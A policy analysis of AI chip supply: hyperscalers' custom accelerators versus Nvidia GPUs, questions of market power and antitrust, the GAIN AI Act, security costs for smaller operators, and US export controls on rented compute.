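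But peak speed is a poor guide to real work. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar on an inference benchmark than Nvidia's GB300, a newer version of Blackwell. Google claims that an Ironwood costs it about 44% less to own and run than a GB200 server. An outside customer would save less, because Google adds a profit margin.

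Designing its own chip can also help a company negotiate lower prices for the Nvidia chips it still buys. AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. If Trainium helped Amazon negotiate 5% off a price of $40,000 per GPU, it would save $4 billion, or eight times the design cost in the example. Nvidia does not publish what it charges each customer, so outsiders cannot tell whether custom chips lower these prices.

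### Four chip programmes

Google has the oldest and largest programme. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, says it has over "100 significant TPU customers" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Amazon also has large outside customers, while Microsoft and Meta still design chips mainly for their own use.

| Chip | Newest generation in use | Main users | Scale |
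|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Eighth: 8t for training, 8i for inference | Google, Anthropic, other cloud customers | About 800,000 shipped in Q3 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Trainium3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon | More than 1 million deployed by December 2025 |
| Microsoft Maia | Maia 200 | Microsoft's Copilot and the OpenAI models it hosts | In service near Des Moines, Iowa, since January 2026 |
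| Meta MTIA | MTIA 300 | Facebook and Instagram | Hundreds of thousands of earlier chips by early 2026 |

On paper, the newer chips are now nearly as fast as Nvidia's. Maia 200 performs about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly the same as Blackwell, and Ironwood performs 4.6 quadrillion. Amazon has concentrated on making cheaper chips and linking more of them together. Trainium4 is a larger step. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it has five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3 and is ten times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. AWS expects Trainium4 systems to enter service in the second half of 2027.

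Meta's chips have a narrower purpose. MTIA 300 trains the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, and later versions are meant to run generative AI as well. Meta plans a new chip about every six months, up to an MTIA 500 in late 2027. This short cycle lets Meta adjust fairly soon if it guesses wrong about what future AI models will need, but it has to pay for new designs more often.

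Microsoft's programme has been slower. Tom's Hardware reports that its Maia 200 chip arrived about six months late, after OpenAI asked for design changes and some of the chip team left. Microsoft says the chip offers 30% better performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. IEEE ComSoc reported that Microsoft planned to unveil Maia 300 in September 2026 and that Anthropic was in talks to rent Microsoft's chips. AI developers are also starting to design their own chips, as their suppliers do. OpenAI is working on one with Broadcom.

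Companies sometimes abandon their own chip programmes. Tesla designed an AI training chip called D1 for its Dojo computer, then disbanded the team in 2025 and continued to rely on Nvidia for training.

### From internal use to outside sales

For years Google kept all its TPUs in its own data centres, first for its own services and later also for cloud customers. Anthropic's TPU agreement of October 2025 showed that a leading AI developer was willing to depend on them. In spring 2026 Google announced that it would also sell TPUs to customers for their own data centres.

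Kurian says Google now earns money from TPUs in three ways. Cloud customers rent them, companies including Anthropic buy them, and Google sells through a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Buyers get a complete system of chips, networking and software, which makes it easier to install hardware designed for Google's own buildings. Oracle and Crux AI, an infrastructure company, have also agreed with Google to offer TPU systems to their customers.

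Google first discussed placing TPUs in the data centres of neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, but The Information reports that these talks largely failed. Google then turned to Fluidstack, a newer company, to help supply TPUs to Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars of the leases and debt involved.

Under such a guarantee, Google has to pay if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent or repay its loans. Landlords and lenders can then treat a young company almost as if it were Google. Google does not have to buy the buildings, but it takes on much of the risk that Fluidstack or its customer runs into trouble. Its support also makes outside demand for TPUs harder to judge, because Google owns part of Anthropic and guarantees some of the data centres where Anthropic will use the chips.

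Google has also discussed setting up companies to borrow money, buy TPUs and lease them to customers. Lenders are familiar with Nvidia GPUs, which they can repossess and sell if a borrower defaults. They have much less reason to expect a good price for used TPUs, because few companies know how to use them.

Executives from three leading neoclouds, Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, told The Information in spring 2026 that they did not plan to adopt TPUs soon. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said that 99% of the demand it saw was for Nvidia GPUs, and that the few customers who asked for TPUs had often worked at Google. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that the biggest users of TPUs also buy huge numbers of GPUs. He argued that even if Nvidia's share fell from 99% to 90%, a neocloud would still do best to concentrate on the 90%.

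These companies are hardly neutral, since Nvidia is their main supplier and an important investor, and rents chips back from some of them. But their reasoning is sound for a company that rents to many smaller customers, few of whom can spend months on software work. Boroditsky expects more variety eventually, if new software makes it easier to use several kinds of chip.

### Amazon's plan to sell Trainium

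Amazon is about a year and a half behind Google in selling its chips for use in other companies' data centres. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI model work, said the company was discussing such sales of Trainium. He mentioned growing demand outside the United States for computing power under local control, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), a Russian-language report. In October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, confirmed that sales would begin in late 2027. Engineers are now testing Trainium in buildings that AWS did not design and with other makers' networking equipment.

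Amazon has already reorganised to sell its chips. Since December 2025 its chip group has reported to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, instead of to the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues say the group has its own profit-and-loss account, and they think rivals' large markups give Amazon a good opportunity to sell its chips for less.

A cloud company that sells a chip can no longer rent it out. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) explains that a sale may bring in money sooner, while renting can produce more revenue and cash over five or six years. At Google's rental price in May 2026, a sixth-generation TPU in constant use would earn about $23,700 a year. But the cloud company has to supply the building, electricity and staff, and the chip may not always have a customer. A sale passes those costs and risks to the buyer, which is attractive when a cloud company has run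 out of power or space.

Sales can still tie up a lot of cash, because the seller pays for components before it delivers the system. 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of an investor call by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports that Alphabet's spending exceeded its cash from operations by $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Most of the spending went on buildings and equipment, but growing stocks of TPUs and a European fine also contributed. Kurian said Google had signed contracts for all the TPU systems in stock. Alphabet expects sales to increase greatly in 2027.

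### How much do outsiders pay?

Headlines about these chip businesses mix payments from customers with imaginary sales inside the same company:

| Figure | What it counts | Money from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: $25 billion a year | Current revenue pace for custom chips, including its ordinary Graviton processors | Presumably, through cloud rental |
| Amazon: $50 billion a year | What the chip business might earn if it sold its chips, including to AWS | Only in part, and hypothetical |
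| Google: amount undisclosed | TPU systems sold to customers, within cloud revenue of $30.7 billion in Q3 2026 | Yes |
| Google: $84 billion in 2027 | Morgan Stanley's August 2026 forecast of TPU sales, excluding cloud rental | Not yet |

Amazon (2026) reports that AWS has an annual revenue run rate of $184 billion, so custom chips account for about 14% of it if all the $25 billion comes from AWS customers. Amazon has not yet sold any Trainium chips directly. TechSpot suggests that chip revenue could reach $100 billion a year by the time direct sales begin, but that figure comes from doubling the hypothetical $50 billion.

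Google first included outside TPU sales in its cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Kurian called them "a meaningful contributor" to growth in the third quarter, but said the cloud business would have grown very strongly without them. He also claims that Google's TPU business is more than twice the size of the next-largest hyperscaler's chip business, but outsiders can't check this without a dollar figure or a definition. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 equals about two thirds of Google Cloud's annualised third-quarter revenue, so it depends on extremely fast growth.

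### Why they still buy from Nvidia

Companies that design their own chips remain some of Nvidia's best customers. AWS says it has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs, even before it adds the next 2 million. Jassy says Amazon installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), or roughly 2.3 million a year. If that pace continued and the 2 million GPUs arrived evenly over two years, a little under half of Amazon's new AI chips would come from Nvidia. Nvidia's share of the computing power would be larger, because its chips are faster than Trainium3.

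Cloud companies have to offer Nvidia GPUs because most of their customers already have software for them. Meta has few cloud customers, but it also agreed in February 2026 to buy millions of Nvidia chips. It uses its own MTIA chips where it runs similar work on a huge scale and can tune its software carefully. It uses Nvidia GPUs to train its most advanced models, where methods change quickly. Buying Nvidia chips also protects a company if its own design is late or disappointing. When Microsoft's Maia 200 was six months late, the company could keep running its services on GPUs.

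Demand is also so high that companies buy whatever chips they can get. Jassy says customers take AWS's new capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it, and Google expects to use more computing power from other companies in the last quarter of 2026. For now, companies mostly use custom chips in addition to the chips they buy from Nvidia. Custom chips would threaten Nvidia more if demand slowed and companies had to choose which chips to stop buying.

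### More designers, the same factories

A company that designs its own chip avoids Nvidia's markup but still needs TSMC and the same memory makers. DeSantis expects getting enough supply from TSMC to be the hardest part of selling Trainium. Companies have a little more choice of design partner. Google, for example, brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, to work on Ironwood alongside Broadcom.

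Custom chips do protect buyers against some problems. If Nvidia raised its prices, delayed a new generation or discovered a serious design fault, a company with a working alternative could shift some of its work. A large customer such as Anthropic can move between TPUs, Trainium and GPUs, although it then depends on companies that sell rival models. (Whether this gives cloud companies too much power is a question for competition authorities.)

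Cloud-designed chips offer almost no protection if TSMC's factories stop working because of an earthquake, a power failure or a war over Taiwan. They also do little to relieve a shortage of packaging or memory. If TSMC has no spare packaging capacity, each additional TPU uses capacity that could have gone to a GPU. Total computing power then rises only if the TPU does more work than the GPU with the same amount of packaging and memory. TSMC aimed to raise its monthly capacity for CoWoS packaging from about 70,000 wafers in 2025 to 120,000 or more in 2026, which would help every chip designer, including Nvidia.

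Trainium3SR could change this balance slightly, because it uses SRAM for work that would otherwise need more high-bandwidth memory. But the foundry makes SRAM as part of the chip, so using more of it would make Amazon less dependent on memory companies and more dependent on foundries. Amazon may also form new ties to Nvidia, since it has designed Trainium4 to work with Nvidia's NVLink networking technology, which will let customers combine the two companies' chips in one cluster.

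Real diversification would require a second foundry that can make the most advanced AI chips in large numbers. Samsung has a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip, and The Information has reported that Anthropic is in talks with Samsung about a custom chip. Chips made by Samsung would reduce dependence on TSMC, but those that use high-bandwidth memory would still need it from one of three companies, including Samsung itself.

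## Do chip and cloud suppliers hold too much power over customers?

A supplier has *market power* if it can raise its prices or worsen its terms without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. Nvidia clearly has some, since it charges several times what its chips cost to produce. Charging high prices is legal in the United States if a company won its position with better products, and European authorities rarely challenge a price just because it is high. Competition law mainly forbids a dominant company from keeping rivals out by means other than better products, such as punishing customers who buy from those rivals.

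How dominant Nvidia is depends on which chips count as substitutes. In the last quarter of 2025 it supplied 65.5% of the computing capacity that the five largest designers shipped. But most of Google's and Amazon's chips went into their own data centres, and Huawei sells mainly in China. An American company that wanted chips for its own data centre could realistically choose only between Nvidia and AMD, and Nvidia supplied 93% of the capacity those two shipped. American courts often infer monopoly power from a lasting share above about 70%, so a case might depend on whether renting a Google TPU is a substitute for buying a GPU. Nvidia can argue this more easily now that Google sells TPUs and Amazon plans to sell its Trainium chips.

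### Queues, discounts and delays

When demand exceeds supply at the going price, the seller decides who waits. A sixth-generation TPU in constant use earns $23,700 a year in rent. At that rate, a cloud company that receives 80,000 chips three months late loses about $474 million in revenue. A supplier could use the queue to reward loyal customers or to hold back a company that is developing a competing chip.

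Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that buyers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to a competitor. Chris MacKenzie of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that Nvidia can move its critics to the back of the line. Neither man is neutral, and neither named a customer whom Nvidia had punished. But the fear of slower deliveries can influence buyers even if Nvidia has never delayed an order in retaliation.

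Nvidia has a reasonable defence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready. Chips delivered too early would sit unused, and customers who order early help Nvidia reserve packaging capacity at TSMC. An investigator could test this explanation against Nvidia's records of orders, promised dates and deliveries. If customers who also bought AMD chips waited longer than equally ready customers who ordered at the same time, readiness would not explain the difference.

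A supplier can also use discounts to penalise customers who buy from rivals. Suppose a customer needs 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, and the supplier offers 10% off everything if the customer buys at least 90% of its chips from that supplier. Buying all of them there costs $3.6 billion. If the customer buys only 80,000, it loses the discount and pays $3.2 billion, which leaves $400 million for the other 20,000 chips. A rival can therefore charge at most $20,000 for an equally good chip. If the customer must also spend $200 million on adapting its software, the rival can charge at most $10,000.

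Large orders can cost less per chip to supply, and a discount may just share that saving with the customer. The saving depends on how many chips the customer buys and has little to do with what it buys elsewhere. A discount for ordering 90,000 chips is therefore easier to justify than one that requires a customer to buy 90% of its chips from the same company.

Even this kind of case is difficult to win. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, largely over rebates to computer makers that bought nearly all their processors from it. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor. Nvidia's large margins would make that even harder to show, because a rival with similar production costs could charge $20,000, or even $10,000, for a chip and still cover the cost of making it. Delays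 could hurt customers as much as losing a discount, and would be harder to find in a contract.

### Chips, software and networks sold together

Nvidia supplies networking equipment and the CUDA software platform as well as GPUs. *Tying* means making customers who want one product take another. A supplier can do it by contract, by pricing the bundle so low that buying the parts separately makes no sense, or by designing products that work properly only with each other. A company that makes better network switches could then lose customers who need GPUs. If that company left the market, a new chip designer would have one fewer networking supplier to work with.

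Combining products can also improve them. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks work as one machine because the same company designed the chips and the links between them, and customers have only one supplier to call when something goes wrong. An authority could test whether the GPUs really run worse with another company's network, and whether customers can buy them alone on terms that let competitors compete to supply the rest of the system. Internal emails might also show whether it was engineers or salespeople who wanted to stop rival equipment from connecting.

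The evidence that Nvidia holds too much power is mixed. Its CUDA licence restricts customers from reverse-engineering the software's output to run it on other companies' chips, which helps to keep existing programs on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia can reply that it spent nearly two decades developing CUDA and has no duty to make it work for competitors. It is also letting Amazon use its NVLink networking with Trainium4, a rival chip. This makes Trainium4 easier to adopt, though it keeps some Nvidia technology in clusters that might otherwise have none.

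China has made the most direct official accusation. In 2020 its competition regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a networking company, on conditions that included not bundling the two companies' products and continuing to supply Chinese customers fairly. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions and China's antitrust law. It gave no details, and it made the announcement during trade talks with the United States. US export controls also limited what Nvidia could supply to Chinese customers. The finding is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia bundled its products.

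### The cost of leaving a cloud

Cloud companies usually let customers bring data in for free but charge them to move it out. These *egress fees* can discourage customers from switching clouds or using two at once. At 5 cents per gigabyte, moving a 1-terabyte model costs $50, which is negligible for an AI developer. Moving 10 petabytes of training video costs $500,000, or about 2.5% of one month's rent for 10,000 chips at the TPU price. But a business that sends 100 terabytes from one cloud to another every day would pay about $1.8 million a year, and might decide to keep everything in one place.

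Moving data out of a cloud uses cables and equipment that somebody has to pay for, so a fee close to the extra cost of sending the data is easy to defend. A fee far above that cost, combined with free transfers in, looks more like a charge for leaving. In early 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft dropped the fee for customers who leave entirely, so it now matters most to those who use several clouds. For AI developers, rewriting software and breaking a long contract are probably larger obstacles to switching.

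The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed the most thorough public study of these problems in July 2025. Its inquiry group found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customers' spending on rented computing infrastructure, with Google a distant third, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. The group concluded that competition was not working well, because egress fees and technical differences made switching harder than it needed to be. It also objected that Microsoft charges more for software such as Windows Server when customers run it on AWS's or Google's cloud.

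The group recommended that the CMA consider, early in 2026, investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have *strategic market status*, which would allow the CMA to set rules of conduct for each company. The group did not impose remedies itself. Its findings concern cloud computing in general, so they are better evidence about an ordinary company that keeps its databases in the cloud than about a laboratory renting 100,000 AI chips.

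The European Commission opened three investigations in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on very large platforms, or *gatekeepers*. Two concern whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should be designated gatekeepers even though neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds for size and users. The Commission aimed to finish these by November 2026. A company has six months to comply after designation, so customers would see no change until about May 2027 even if the Commission decided on schedule. The third, which the Commission expected to take 18 months, concerns whether the Act's rules, written mainly for consumer services such as app stores and search engines, suit the cloud.

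### Investments that come back as orders

When Amazon or Google invests in Anthropic, or Nvidia invests in a neocloud, some or all of the money can return to the investor as revenue.

Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the company's chips at $35,000 each. If each chip costs $6,400 to make, as a Blackwell B200 does, the chip company has in effect exchanged chips that cost it about $1.8 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. But if other customers would have bought the same chips at full price, it has given up $10 billion of sales to get those shares. Such deals are therefore much cheaper for a supplier when demand is weak, which is also when they do most to make demand look stronger than it is.

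A chip or cloud supplier that invests in an AI developer can harm competition if it requires the developer to use its products, since a rival without billions to invest may lose the business even with a better product. Such investments can also help competition, because new AI developers need enormous sums before they have much revenue, and a supplier may understand their prospects better than a bank does. The terms of the deal help show which effect is more likely. If a developer may spend the money anywhere and still chooses the investor's chips at the ordinary price, it probably wants them. It is less free to choose if it must spend the money with the investor or needs permission to use another supplier.

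The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required companies to hand over confidential documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud companies had received shares or rights to revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services. FTC staff warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, reduce other companies' access to chips and engineers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about developers that compete with them.

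The report describes risks and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman days later, supported publishing the facts but objected to the report's discussion of possible future harm. OpenAI and Anthropic now each rent from several cloud companies, which has eased the concern about dependence on a single one. A smaller developer with only one backer would find it harder to negotiate the right to do this.

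### The Justice Department's inquiries into Nvidia

Most public information about the US Justice Department's inquiries comes from unnamed sources. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal*, a report by Stan (2026), describes a years-long investigation of Nvidia's conduct that began under President Biden. Journalists have since reported two narrower inquiries, one into a December 2025 deal in which Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology and hired Ross and other executives, and the other into Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

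| Subject | What journalists report | What the parties have said |
|---|---|---|
| Wider conduct | Officials are examining Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it put pressure on buyers | Nvidia said in 2024 that it had not received a subpoena, after Bloomberg reported one |
| Groq licence | The department opened an inquiry soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information | Nvidia calls the deal an example of the American system "working as designed" |
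| Hugging Face purchase | Officials are asking whether Nvidia would control an important route for distributing AI and could use it against rivals | Nvidia declined to comment on the inquiry, but has promised to keep the site open |

The department declined to comment on the Hugging Face inquiry, citing its usual policy. It said only that it would continue to prioritise advancing "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. It has not publicly accused Nvidia of any antitrust violation in these matters.

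The Groq inquiry is about whether Nvidia avoided a merger review. Companies must report large mergers in advance, and the government can sue to block them. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the licence is non-exclusive and Groq still exists, so officials would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger even though Nvidia had not bought the company. Evidence that Groq could still develop and sell competitive chips would help Nvidia, but Groq's continued legal existence would matter less if it had lost the people it needed to do so.

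The News International's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $17B Groq AI licensing deal over antitrust evasion concerns* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice might seek a fine but is unlikely to undo the deal. Press estimates value the deal at $17 billion to $20 billion. The maximum penalty for failing to report a merger was $53,088 a day in 2025. A full year of that penalty would be about $19 million, or 0.1% of the lower estimate, which would hardly deter a company as rich as Nvidia.

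Hugging Face makes no rival chips, but as its owner Nvidia could give prominence to models that run best on Nvidia GPUs, or let support for AMD chips and TPUs deteriorate. It might also learn which developers were trying other hardware. Developers can publish the same model on several sites, so the danger depends on how easily they would leave if Nvidia favoured its own hardware. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, which gives officials time to act beforehand.

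These inquiries are separate from the investigations into chip smuggling. *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查* (杨, 2026) says Semafor reported in November that one Justice Department investigation concerned Nvidia and competition, while two others concerned Megaspeed and Supermicro. According to sources in ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026), Nvidia received subpoenas in the smuggling case as a witness and is not its subject. France's competition authority is investigating Nvidia separately.

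### The GAIN AI Act: who would have moved up the queue?

Governments can change who gets chips even when competition is not their aim. The clearest example is the GAIN AI Act, an American proposal of 2025 that would have put US buyers ahead of buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted a licence to export advanced data-centre chips to one of these countries would first have had to:

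1. Announce the chips publicly and give US buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them.
2. Give preference to any US buyer who asked and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
3. Certify that it had no backlog of US orders for these or similar chips, and could not reasonably foresee the export causing one in the next 12 months.
4. Certify that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

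The government would have had to refuse a licence without these certifications. The bill covered some slower chips as well as the fastest ones, including the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under earlier export rules. The H20's total processing performance is about 2,370, just below the bill's lowest relevant threshold of 2,400, but the bill also covered chips whose memory can deliver 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the H20's delivers about 4,000.

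Supporters of the GAIN AI Act argued that American companies were waiting for chips that might go to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, told Transformer that every Nvidia chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere.

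Nvidia said the bill tried "to solve a problem that does not exist" and would restrict competition worldwide. It also said that selling the H20 did not affect its ability to supply other products. That is believable for H20s already in a warehouse, but less so for new ones, because the H20 and Nvidia's better chips all need scarce memory and packaging. The chips use different versions of both, however, so cancelling one H20 would not automatically let Nvidia make another Blackwell.

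Some of Nvidia's largest customers took a different view. Microsoft had publicly backed the bill, Amazon's cloud officials had privately told Senate staff they supported it, and Anthropic was also in favour, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed but could not immediately verify. Google and Meta had taken no position. The bill would have given all three supporters priority over Chinese buyers. But in October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief said the company had been short of space or power, not really chips, and Amazon's chief executive suggested that power might be the bottleneck.

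InvestingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) offers another reason for the two companies' support. The bill would have let "trusted" American companies ship chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence. For a cloud company building around the world, that might have been worth more than getting Nvidia's chips sooner.

Small buyers had less to gain from the bill, although Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of its sponsors, presented it as protection for "small businesses and startups", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The bill expressly did not authorise officials to choose between American buyers, so Nvidia could still have supplied Microsoft before a start-up. The short deadlines also favoured companies with cash and a building ready.

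Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) makes a broader case against the bill. It argues that foreign customers would be reluctant to negotiate a purchase that an American buyer could take over at the last moment, which might lower the price of US chips. Companies could not reliably predict a backlog a year ahead because they depend on outside factories, and officials might later judge an honest forecast harshly. If American suppliers left China, Chinese suppliers would replace them. The objection about foreign customers is less persuasive when a supplier can sell everything it makes, but the one about forecasting is strong. The paper opposes the bill even though Amazon and Microsoft, which both donate to Brookings, reportedly supported it.

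The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* describes how the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop it. Congress left it out of the final bill that December, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls a major win for Nvidia.

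Part of the idea survived in a January 2026 rule, under which the Commerce Department considers licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. According to the Federal Register (2026), an exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient and that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips. The computing power it sends to China and Macau must also be less than half of what it has shipped to American customers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A company that had shipped a million of these chips to American users could send just under 500,000 to China. The rule protects American buyers but does not give them a formal chance to claim each shipment.

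The AI OVERWATCH Act, a successor to the GAIN AI Act, may go further. It would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced AI chips would not undermine US supply or divert foundry capacity, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a statement by its sponsor. Officials would then be answerable for a forecast that companies now make themselves. On 4 December 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the next defence bill, which was not yet law.

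### Do security rules favour the largest companies?

Some security costs barely depend on a company's size. It needs a team to watch for intruders, a scheme for vetting staff and people who can deal with auditors, whether it runs ten thousand chips or a million. Suppose that these cost $50 million a year, and that each chip earns $23,700:

| Chips operated | Security cost per chip | Share of rental revenue |
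|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $50 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | $500 | 2% |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | 21% |
| 2,000 | $25,000 | More than all of it |

The $50 million is an assumption, and guards, shielding and encryption equipment cost more as a company adds sites. The table also assumes that every operator needs the same protection. A small cloud company that rents chips to biologists does not hold a frontier model's weights, so it does not need defences against a top-priority operation by a foreign state. Regulators could reduce the burden by basing requirements on what a site holds, and by letting small operators share monitoring services or rent space in a building that has already passed inspection.

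If a small company holds something that a hostile state wants, a lighter security standard would help the company compete but put everyone else at risk. It would be better to help fund the company's defences with public money. The government could also test common equipment once and publish the results, so that each buyer does not have to pay for its own tests.

By itself, an exemption based on nationality favours American companies more than it favours large ones. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips for third-party data centres abroad, but exempted some companies headquartered in the United States. This helps Amazon, Microsoft and Google against foreign cloud companies. It may equally help CoreWeave, a much smaller American company, against Nebius, which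 is based in Amsterdam.

The conditions for an exemption can still favour large companies. To become a trusted company under the GAIN AI Act, an applicant would have needed physical and digital security measures and an annual audit or attestation. It could not have placed most of its computing power outside the United States, and owners in countries of concern could not have held more than 10% of the company. A hyperscaler with a million H100-equivalents at home could have put almost as many abroad. An American start-up that wanted to build its first 20,000 in Malaysia would not have qualified until it had at least as many at home. The rule had a security purpose because it would have kept most of each company's chips within easy reach of American officials, but it would also have protected established companies from newcomers that specialised in foreign markets.

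An authority could measure these effects by comparing how long large and small applicants wait for approval, how much they pay per chip to comply, and how many give up. A higher failure rate among small companies would show a fault in the process if their security was equally good, but not if they failed because their security was worse, since the rule is meant to reject applicants with weak security.

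### What could governments do about it?

*Interoperability*, the ability of different companies' products to work together, makes it easier for customers to leave. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch, and from 12 January 2027 it bans switching charges. For chips, an authority could require a dominant supplier to publish the details that other companies need to connect their equipment, or to stop restricting software that translates programs to run on rival hardware. The supplier would then have to support connections it did not choose, and may be slower to change its designs. Such duties can also conflict with security, because every extra connection needs protection and the draft standard for SL5 calls for very few trusted suppliers.

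Fair-access rules are a more direct response to favouritism in a shortage. A supplier might have to write down how it allocates chips, let an independent auditor compare the policy with actual deliveries, and promise not to penalise customers who buy elsewhere. Customers' names and prices could stay confidential. The rules would have to let suppliers skip a customer for good reason, such as an unfinished building. They would not increase the supply of chips, so moving a start-up up the queue would push another customer back.

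*Merger review* can stop suppliers from gaining too much power. The FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, partly because Nvidia's competitors rely on Arm's designs, and Nvidia abandoned the deal in 2022. Licences and partnerships often fall outside merger review. In 2024 and 2025 the CMA decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, or Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, as mergers. Governments could require companies to report any large deal that combines a technology licence with hiring most of a rival's leaders. This would let officials examine the deal before the staff left, without prohibiting it. A stricter rule might discourage investors from backing new chip companies, because a sale to a larger company is one of the main ways investors get their money back.

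Governments can also provide *public compute*, which means buying chips and sharing them with researchers and small companies. These projects are usually small. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, about 0.3% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of that year. A project of this size can help a university department a great deal, but it is too small to affect Nvidia's prices. If governments buy only Nvidia GPUs, they also increase demand for Nvidia's chips and train another generation of researchers on CUDA. Buying some AMD chips, TPUs or Trainium as well, and publishing the software that researchers write for them, would make those chips easier for later customers to adopt.

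## How do export controls reach chips that are rented rather than shipped?

An *export control* requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology to certain countries, users or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep the best AI chips out of China. But a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia, send its data and programs over the internet and get back a trained model, without anyone breaking the rules on shipments. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, began to require licences for chips used in this way.

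### Four years of changing limits

US controls apply to almost every leading AI chip, even one that is shipped directly from TSMC in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the US government claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and TSMC depends on all three.

The controls of October 2022 covered chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with one another. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and went on selling to China. A year later BIS dropped the test of link speed and based its limits mainly on *total processing performance* (TPP):

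TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or half as many 16-bit operations, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 either way. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China, as did some slower chips with high performance for their area. BIS also began to require licences for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary.

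In its last days the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, while most other countries would have faced national caps, typically 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Some cloud companies could have qualified to exceed the cap. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Chip companies and several foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, only in November 2026.

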